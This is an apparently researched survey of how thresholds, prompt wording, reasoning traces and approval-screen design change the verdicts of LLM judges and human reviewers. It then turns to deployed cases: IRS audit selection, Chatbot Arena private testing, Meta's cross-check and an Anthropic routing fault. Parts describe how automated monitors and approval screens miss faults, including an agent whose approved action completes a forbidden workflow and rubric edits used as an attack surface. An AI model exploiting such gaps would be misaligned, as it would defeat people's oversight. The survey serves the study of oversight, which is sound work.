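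In a signal detection analysis that treats deciding a claim as the positive response and compares cases with the evidence present or withheld, d' is about 1.5 for the smaller judge and 1.4 for the larger, so they distinguished the two situations about equally well. The larger judge had a higher criterion, at 0.75 compared with 0.30, meaning it decided claims less readily. Replacing the smaller judge with the larger would therefore reduce unsupported verdicts but leave more cases undecided. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that the pattern may not hold for other tasks or models, because earlier work on question answering found that large models were more likely to answer without sufficient context. They had also developed the judge's prompt on the smaller model.

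Requiring quotations did not solve the problem either. In a more elaborate procedure, some models proposed quotations for or against the claim, software checked that each quotation existed, and another model judged what it established. With the evidence withheld, the version built on the smaller model still reached a verdict on 38 claims. One was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The procedure judged this false based on a genuine but irrelevant quotation, which came from a passage about a different story and mentioned a prank website called React 365.

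The effect of missing evidence on a real pipeline depends on how the pipeline handles undecided cases. If it sends them to a person, the review takes longer. If it treats them as "no fault found", they pass, as the file without a warning did in the release review. A judge that may answer only "pass" or "fail" cannot report the problem.

This experiment shows what could happen in the extreme case where a retrieval threshold drops every relevant passage. A typical change would drop only a few passages. The remaining evidence might then look complete, and a judge could be less likely to notice the gap than when every passage is about something else. Pavlíček and colleagues did not test that case.

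### Thresholds for searching and for giving up

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) varied real thresholds in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Their judge decides whether another model has answered a factual question correctly. It first gives a verdict without searching the web, and the system measures the judge's uncertainty as −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge assigns to "true". Uncertainty is highest when p is one half. If it is at or below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise the system searches the web, adds the top three results and runs the judge again. If the new uncertainty is above a second threshold, the judge abstains and leaves the case to a person.

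An operator sets these thresholds indirectly, by choosing the highest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts. The system then uses answers with known labels to find the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate stays within that limit. The results below are for a judge with 8 billion parameters on questions that require combining several facts. The last column is the product of the two before it.

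| Error rate allowed | Verdicts accepted without a person | Wrong among those accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | – | 0 |
| 10% | 4% | 5% | 2 |
| 15% | 49% | 13% | 64 |
| 20% | 74% | 18% | 133 |
| 25% | 96% | 23% | 221 |

Raising the limit from 15% to 20% doubles the number of wrong verdicts that no person sees, because the system accepts more verdicts and a larger share of them are wrong. The guarantee holds at every setting because it covers only the error rate among accepted verdicts. Someone responsible for oversight would also need to know how many verdicts the system accepts.

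The experiment also compares verdicts on the same answers with and without evidence. On the PopQA question set, the same judge assessed 44% of another model's answers correctly when it relied on its own knowledge and 88% when it had three search results. On a general trivia set, the figures were 71% and 84%. Evidence matters most when the judge doesn't already know the answer. For 14% to 29% of answers, however, the search results made the judge less certain.

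The evidence can change even when the settings stay the same. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months. Of all the top results from the two searches, fewer than half on average appeared in both. The error rate still stayed within the chosen limits, so these thresholds still worked with different pages of similar quality. A language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, and no person reviewed the abstentions, so the results can't show how well the complete pipeline would work.

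Badshah and colleagues also varied the number of search results, using a larger model's answers and an error limit of 20%. On three of the four sets of questions, going from three results to nine changed the share of accepted verdicts by at most one percentage point. On PopQA the share fell from 48% to 36%, which raised the share of answers left for a person from 52% to 64%, while the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at about 18%. The paper describes the results as stable, but an engineer who expected extra search results only to help the judge could end up overloading the reviewers. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying a retrieval threshold, although it changed how many results were included rather than how relevant each one had to be.

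## Experiments on how wording and presentation move verdicts

A verdict can change even when the case and its evidence stay the same. To test this, researchers keep both fixed and vary the judge's instructions, the account that comes with the output, or the screen a reviewer sees.

### Two wordings of the same instruction

Changing the standard in a judge's instructions is direct interference, but teams also reword instructions to make them clearer or cheaper to run, and the tuning loop in *PromptOps* does so automatically. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording is harmless when the judge is still asked for the same decision, using 25 judges from eight developers.

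The experiment used 880 items that people had already labelled. Depending on the task, the judge decided whether a statement was true, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages or picked the better of two answers. Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

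Counting how often the two wordings produce different verdicts would overstate the effect, because a language model may answer differently when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore ran each instruction twice and used the judge's agreement with itself as a baseline:

ΔJSS = JSS(reworded) − JSS(repeated)

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two runs give the same verdict. A negative difference means that verdicts match less often when the instruction is reworded than when it is simply repeated. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of items when it got the same instruction twice, but on only 79.2% when the wording changed, a loss of 0.206.

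The average loss across the judges was 0.181 for coherence ratings, 0.057 for factual accuracy, 0.045 for choosing the better answer and 0.034 for relevance. Models from the same developer tend to behave alike. After the researchers allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 0.02, the smallest loss they considered important in practice.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which allows a judge's ratings to differ in more ways. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the loss fell to 0.074. This figure is more useful for a pipeline that passes any work rated 4 or higher. In 1,000 cases, rewording the instruction would change about 74 more outcomes than rerunning the old one.

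A low baseline can also hide an effect. One DeepSeek judge lost only 0.002 on coherence, but it repeated its own rating on just 63% of items, so it had little agreement left to lose. The researchers excluded results from the averages when a judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of items. Haiku's loss on coherence shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 when it ran inside an agent harness, the software through which a model works as an agent, because its agreement with itself fell to 68.4%. A team that wants to know how sensitive its judge is should therefore measure that sensitivity in the setup it uses.

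The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions require the same judgement. Such a check matters because Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version in which one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, making consistent judges look inconsistent. The score also doesn't distinguish rejections that become approvals from approvals that become rejections. If a new wording causes equal numbers of each, the judge's rejection rate stays the same, and a dashboard that tracks only that rate won't show the change.

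Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, and on average 13.6% of its verdicts went against its majority verdict for that question. Yagubyan then wrote a second prompt template and ran each template 20 times on ten of the questions. The majority verdict differed between templates in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Taking a majority removes most of the random variation, and Yagubyan's reliability figures suggest that chance would account for about one of the five.

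That effect is larger than most of those in *JudgeSense*, but the test's design made a large effect more likely. The second template also told the judge to work step by step, so it changed more than the wording. The two answers were also close in quality, both averaging above 9 out of 10, and a small influence can change the verdict when answers are that close.

### Reversing what the rubric means

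A change in a criterion's meaning should alter many more verdicts than a change in its wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether an answer met a criterion. Another model then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the judge assessed the same answer again.

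The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs for answers from the Gemma model and 32.2% for answers from the LLaMA model. In most of the other pairs (82.4% and 64.7% of all pairs, respectively), the judge found that the answer violated both the criterion and its opposite.

Some of those double rejections may be correct, since an answer that mentions no dose satisfies neither "states the correct dose" nor "states a wrong dose". A second test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. These results imply that it rejected 60% of the violating answers and 41% of the satisfying ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of only 0.5. The model that wrote the answers was small and may have written some badly, although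 the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier that was given the criterion but not the answer, and it predicted the judge's verdicts well above chance. The judge may be reacting to the rubric's phrasing, or some criteria may simply be harder to meet.

Judges can change their verdicts when an instruction is reworded, yet keep them when a criterion is reversed. These results come from different judges and tasks, and reversing a criterion did change more verdicts than rewording an instruction typically does. The results are also compatible, because *JudgeSense* measures consistency, not correctness. A judge that called every criterion violated would give the same verdicts under any rewording, so a judge can pass a test of stability without following its instructions.

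Reading a proposed edit is thus a poor way to predict its effect. An edit that preserves the meaning may still change verdicts, probably most often in close cases, and a team may believe it has closed a gap by tightening a rule when the edit changed almost nothing. Freezing the judge's prompt prevents accidental changes but doesn't help if the judge was already ignoring the prompt. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that rubric edits can pass benchmark checks and still shift a judge's preferences on other material.

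When a verdict changes with the presentation, the change can at least be used as a warning that the verdict may be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 judges whose majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. Where they had the data, they checked whether verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped or the rubric was changed. They combined the results with measures of the judges' uncertainty and disagreement to give each item a risk score.

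On LLMBar, a benchmark for following instructions, the panel was wrong on 37% of all items but on only 24% of the half with the lowest risk scores. With the best of the simpler methods, which didn't use sensitivity to presentation, the second figure was 26.5%. Because there were only about 80 test items, the difference between 24% and 26.5% is weak evidence that using sensitivity to presentation helps.

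### A detailed account of the work

The earlier example of a criterion shift came from a restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues. They kept the answer and the evidence fixed and varied the account of the work, which they call a procedural trace.

Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as budget, food and service. The judge saw the candidates, excerpts from real customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommended restaurant either met every criterion or failed exactly one, and the excerpts always included a review that revealed the failure. The recommendation came with one of four traces:

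- no trace at all;
- a concise summary in four steps;
- a detailed check of each criterion;
- the same detailed check, plus a claim to have re-examined one criterion, which was false when the recommendation was faulty.

The researchers also varied whether each review carried a label naming its restaurant. Five judges assessed every combination three times, producing 4,551 usable judgements.

The traces did not fool the judges. At every level of detail they rejected more than 99% of the faulty recommendations, and 98% of those rejections named the criterion that the restaurant had actually failed. But three of the five judges also rejected more of the sound recommendations as the trace became more elaborate:

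| Judge | Sound work rejected, reviews unlabelled: no trace → false-check trace | Sound work rejected, reviews labelled: no trace → false-check trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were the only frontier models in the experiment, and their verdicts changed little. Without labels, their wrongful rejection rates went from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but the researchers couldn't distinguish either trend from zero. The two models share a developer and differ from the other three judges in several ways, including how they were trained, so the experiment can't show what made them steadier.

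Labels helped because an unlabelled complaint about high prices could refer to any of the restaurants. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections without labels, the judge's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. With labels, that reason never appeared. A real pipeline can create the same problem if its retriever joins passages without recording what each one is about, so changing the format of the evidence could affect verdicts as much as changing the trace.

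Even with labels, rejections rose as the trace became more detailed. In many of the remaining cases, no review confirmed that the restaurant met a criterion, and the judge treated that criterion as failed. Length alone doesn't explain the rise, since Qwen rejected slightly more sound work with the detailed trace (98%) than with the longer one that added a false check (96%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a trace with more claims gives the judge more to verify.

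The judge's stated confidence may not reveal these mistakes either. When Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation, its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100, compared with 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. A rule that sends low-confidence verdicts to a person would miss most of these errors.

Across all five judges, without labels, a detailed trace raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60% of sound work and cut missed faults from 1.4% to zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the work is faulty, the detailed trace is worthwhile only when a missed fault does about fifteen times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. In the earlier example, only 100 of 10,000 daily cases are faulty. At the same rates, a detailed trace would lead a judge that checked every case to wrongly reject about 2,080 more sound cases a day and catch one or two more faults. If those cases went to reviewers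 who can handle 500 a day, the extra rejections alone would be about four times their capacity.

The experiment's main limit is that the judge could always see the review that exposed the fault. The results therefore don't show whether a confident trace would lead the judge to pass a faulty case if a retrieval threshold had excluded that review. The tasks also cover only one fairly simple kind of decision.

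### What an approval screen shows

Many AI agents ask a person to approve an action before taking it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the approval screen affects the decision. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The request to send that file names an approved recipient and an ordinary attachment, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

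The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, 20 to each. The first screen briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect in one place, without indicating whether it broke the rules. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for 960 in total. The last two columns below are calculated from the pooled counts, with refusal as the positive response.

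| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The fuller screens made reviewers better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and also more likely to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising it may have helped further, but the experiment doesn't establish this. After adjustment, the estimated effect of reorganising was a 7.9-percentage-point fall in unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise.

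A team could easily make the opposite change, replacing the full log with a short description to simplify the screen. Reviewers would then decide in less than half the time and approve slightly more legitimate requests. Both would look like improvements, but reviewers would also approve more than half of the unsafe requests, up from about a third.

These rates may not carry over to real work. The volunteers were unpaid, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Real reviewers see a far smaller share of unsafe requests, and may miss more of them because of the prevalence effect. The reorganised screen did not reduce wrong approvals when a violation depended on a link across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the log, and the same number with the reorganised screen.

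A clearer display can also raise confidence without improving decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects, which caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a defect. That experiment varied the kind of fault, not the presentation, but it shows why reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of whether a new display works.

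### Explanations and overreliance

Researchers usually define overreliance on an AI system as accepting its incorrect output or leaving a decision to it when one shouldn't (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Explanations are supposed to reduce overreliance by giving people something to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI system's predictions more often when a language model explained them, but they did not get better at spotting errors, and their decisions were no more accurate on average. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at following correct ones more often than incorrect ones. Explanations led people to follow both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for incorrect predictions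 as for correct ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People agreed with 89.2% of a language model's correct answers when they saw its explanations, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answers. With explanations, they also recovered from 47.5% of its incorrect answers, up from 27.5%, but that still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

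The type of task may explain the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text, which they can't do for a prediction about the world. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports results that fit this account. In its experiment, 208 people judged an AI system's fact-checks with or without explanations and with or without the underlying evidence, and access to the evidence strongly affected how well the system supported their decisions. If this account is right, a prompt edit that adds explanations is riskier in a pipeline where reviewers can't see the sources.

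Explanations seem to push people and judges in different directions. People in the prediction experiment became more likely to accept the output, while the susceptible judges in the restaurant experiment became more likely to reject it. If a pipeline sends work that a judge rejects to a person for a final decision, a prompt edit that adds a detailed explanation could send more sound cases to that person and also make them more likely to approve the faulty ones. Chen and colleagues did not give their restaurant tasks to people, so nobody has measured both effects on the same cases.

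### Seeing the model's answer first

Another setting is whether reviewers see the model's answer before examining the evidence or after forming their own view. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who saw the answer first and then tried to check it.

In one of the two studies, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers gave their initial probabilities, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

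After their research, the freelancers were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't help, as participants who had it were right on 73% of questions and those without it on 74%.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, but the study did not isolate the cause. A question that misleads GPT-4 may also lead people to misleading sources, whether or not they have seen its answer. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right. This suggests that seeing the answer made little difference to overall accuracy, but the group is too small to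 be sure.

Their other study gave 192 people four questions each and let them consult an older OpenAI model before answering. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but those who read both sides did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

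Still, it shows how a team could misjudge such a feature. The model was right on three of every four questions, so a benefit confined to its mistakes barely changed overall accuracy. A team that looked only at that figure might remove the second argument to save reading time, and lose some protection against the mistakes that review is meant to catch.

### Whether oversight wears reviewers down

These experiments all measure how people respond to a particular presentation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that overseeing AI agents gradually erodes the abilities oversight requires. As agents do more of the work, people practise their skills less and lose track of what is happening. They also face a stream of approval requests that are nearly always fine, and may stop reading them closely. If developers then train models on these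 people's feedback, the poor oversight could affect the next model too.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it. They draw on decades of research into automation and on newer studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, but they report no experiment showing that people who oversee agents catch fewer faults over time. The claim is plausible, and it supports their proposals to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and add deliberate pauses before important decisions. But an operator can't learn from it how fast reviewers decline or which settings speed up the decline.

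Short experiments can't supply those figures. A session in the approval-screen study lasted about 20 minutes, long enough to compare four screens but too short to show how months of routine approvals affect a reviewer. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a screen that did well in such a test could lead to worse decisions six months later, even if nobody changed a setting.

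## What deployed systems show

Deployed systems run for years on real cases, so their records can show effects that are too slow or too rare for a short experiment. These records are harder to interpret than experimental results because operators often change several things at once and seldom check the cases that never reached a reviewer. The US tax authority is an exception on the second point because it also audits some returns at random.

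### Which errors a tax audit looks for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one tax return in 200. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025). They estimated race from names and addresses, because the IRS doesn't record it, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

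The gap was about as large among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Software selects most of the EITC returns that are audited, and it doesn't use race as an input. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the gap to the kind of error the IRS looked for. Taxpayers can pay too little by wrongly claiming a credit or by hiding income, and the main IRS program for EITC audits looked for wrongly claimed credits.

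To test other aims, the researchers used the random audits, which also reveal errors on returns that a risk score would have passed over. They ranked EITC returns in four ways and selected the top 1.45%, which matches the actual audit rate for these claimants:

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax | Returns with hidden business income |
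|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| True credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |

Targeting total underreporting reversed the gap. Large credit errors from wrongly claimed children were more common on Black claimants' returns, while the largest amounts of hidden business income were more common on other claimants' returns.

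Auditors would barely have seen the difference in their success rate. Of the returns selected for predicted credit errors, 89% underreported tax, compared with 90% of those selected for predicted total underreporting. An auditor working on either group would find a problem on nearly every return and have no reason to suspect that the other group had larger problems.

The IRS might still have had a practical reason for its choice. An EITC audit cost about $23 on average, or $370 if the return had substantial business income. Switching from credit errors to total underreporting would raise the cost of these audits roughly tenfold, although the extra tax detected would far exceed the added cost. With a fixed number of trained auditors, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first.

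The evidence about the effect of the selection aim is strong, but the IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so the simulation only approximates them. When the simulation aimed at predicted credit errors, it produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual 1.96. With perfect knowledge of credit errors, the gap would have been 1.08 points. Uneven prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father.

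Audit results can also influence who is audited next. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* explains that the IRS counts an audit as finding an error if the taxpayer doesn't respond to its letters. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond, and the division responsible used past results to plan new audits. A group that often doesn't answer letters could therefore appear to make more errors than it does.

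The gap came to light because a 2021 executive order directed federal agencies to assess racial equity in their programs. Treasury economists then gave Stanford researchers access to anonymised tax returns that outsiders could not normally study (Stanford HAI, 2023). The IRS acknowledged the problem in 2023 and, in a letter to Congress, described a first change to how its risk scoring handles information about where children live (IRS, 2023).

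According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS then introduced a new scoring model, filled in missing data about parents and cut new EITC audits by 53%, from 183,607 to 86,521. The results are harder to assess because the IRS had not set a measurable goal for reducing the racial gap and considered it too early to report the new model's effect.

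The cut alone could narrow the gap in audit rates without making selection more even. If the IRS halved both groups' audit rates from the table, the gap would shrink from about 2 percentage points to 1, but the IRS would still audit Black claimants at 2.9 times the rate of others.

### Which models the voters see

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by people's votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points to about 52%.

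Arena ranks models by users' votes, but it decides how often each model appears and lets developers test several unreleased versions before choosing one to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied both practices using 2 million votes and found large differences between companies. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's matchups, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller developer. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without telling their developers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

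Private testing can raise a published score even if Arena counts every vote correctly. If a developer tests many versions and publishes the one with the highest score, that score will usually reflect luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

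Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

A more serious dispute concerns the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the result depends almost entirely on how much the simulated versions are assumed to vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

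The estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes real differences between versions, while Arena's simulation uses identical versions and so measures only luck. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators argue that real differences are not a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That argument depends on the version that wins the most votes also being the most useful one.

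The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly released version as a separate entry. Willison criticised their first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* for not addressing the central complaint, that developers could test dozens of versions and publish only the best.

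Arena said it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that Arena reweights the votes so that scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling rates. Reweighting can correct for uneven sampling, but a rarely shown model will still have a less certain score. Reweighting also doesn't change how much developers learn about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site.

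The Leaderboard Illusion reports an experiment that trained a model with and without Arena data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better with human voters. The objection limits what the experiment proves, but a developer with more data about the prompts and votes probably has some advantage.

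Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of their models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena was defending its reputation. It said any company could test private versions if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. Some of the disagreement was only about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of under 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead, but Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately from those with only open weights, and the two categories together make up 38.6%.

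Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. Developers may still test several versions and keep the results of unreleased ones private. Singh and colleagues had no access to those results, so nobody outside Arena and the companies can calculate how much the 27 tests helped Meta.

### Which posts Meta's reviewers see

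Meta's cross-check program gave posts by listed users extra human review. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post as soon as its systems flagged the post as breaking the rules. A flagged post by a listed user stayed up until reviewers had taken another look. This added scrutiny to removal decisions, but it also gave harmful posts more time to spread.

The public learned of the program in 2021 from The Wall Street Journal. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the newspaper's account of a 2019 internal review that called the favouritism "not publicly defensible". The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, found in a 2022 opinion that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, partly because the program could send reviewers more posts than they could handle. The Board recommended a separate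 queue for users whose posts matter for human rights, such as journalists, so that they would not compete with Meta's business partners for reviewers' time.

The cross-check list changed who got review and how long posts stayed up. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its usual ones, so it is unknown whether the extra review prevented enough wrongful removals to justify the delay.

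In January 2025 Meta made a broader change, this time publicly. For less severe violations it relied more on users' reports, and it required its automated systems to be more confident before removing a post. It also turned off some systems that made too many mistakes and sent some removals through several layers of review. In the first results, published in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the US fell by half and users appealed less often. Meta also removed less content in many policy areas and found a smaller share of it before anyone reported it. By the second quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), US mistakes had fallen by more than 75%.

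SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that the improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations. That is plausible, because a company can reduce mistaken removals by removing fewer posts. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them by mistake. If a higher threshold cuts this to 370 removals, 37 of them by mistake, mistakes fall by 75% and the share of removals that are correct rises from 85% to 90%. But the system also removes only 333 posts that break the rules, down from 850.

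Prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts breaking the rules, offers a check on this. Meta estimates it by having people label samples, so it can include violations that the automated systems missed. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, Meta has reported:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
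| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the rise can't all be attributed to the higher thresholds. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase largely to the change in labelling, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. Unless Meta relabels the older samples under the new procedure, outsiders can't separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the labelling.

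The fall at the end of 2025 is better evidence that detection settings matter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a drop of about a fifth to adjustments to detection, but doesn't describe the adjustments or rule out other causes. Meta also says it will start using AI to help measure prevalence, which could again make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

In early 2025, Meta also reported using language models to take posts out of review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, as in the experiments on queues, but Meta hasn't reported how often those confident decisions were wrong. User reports may reveal some of the errors. However, complaints are likely to reveal more of the wrongful removals than of the missed violations, because people whose posts Meta wrongly removes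 have a stronger reason to complain than people who scroll past a violation.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the share of correct removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Neither figure measures how much violating content Meta's systems left up.

### A routing change that enlarged a fault

A settings change can also affect the quality of a system's work without the usual checks detecting it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs.

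The fault began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Anthropic reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

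The first stage would have been hard to detect by checking average quality. If a misrouted answer is 20 percentage points more likely to be bad, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests raises the overall share of bad answers by only 0.16 points, which is easy to mistake for chance. At 16% of requests, the increase is 3.2 points. A random sample of 100 requests from the first stage would have had only about a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

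Users complained about the decline, but their reports conflicted because many were still getting normal answers. The other two faults, which began on 25 and 26 August, made diagnosis harder by adding different symptoms. According to InfoQ (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the faults went unnoticed internally for too long.

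Unlike the other changes, this one affected which server did the work, not which cases went to review. It matters for oversight because a model used as a judge may run on the same servers. A team that used Sonnet 4 to check another system's output could have received worse verdicts during those weeks without changing the judge or any of its own settings. Anthropic did not report whether this happened.

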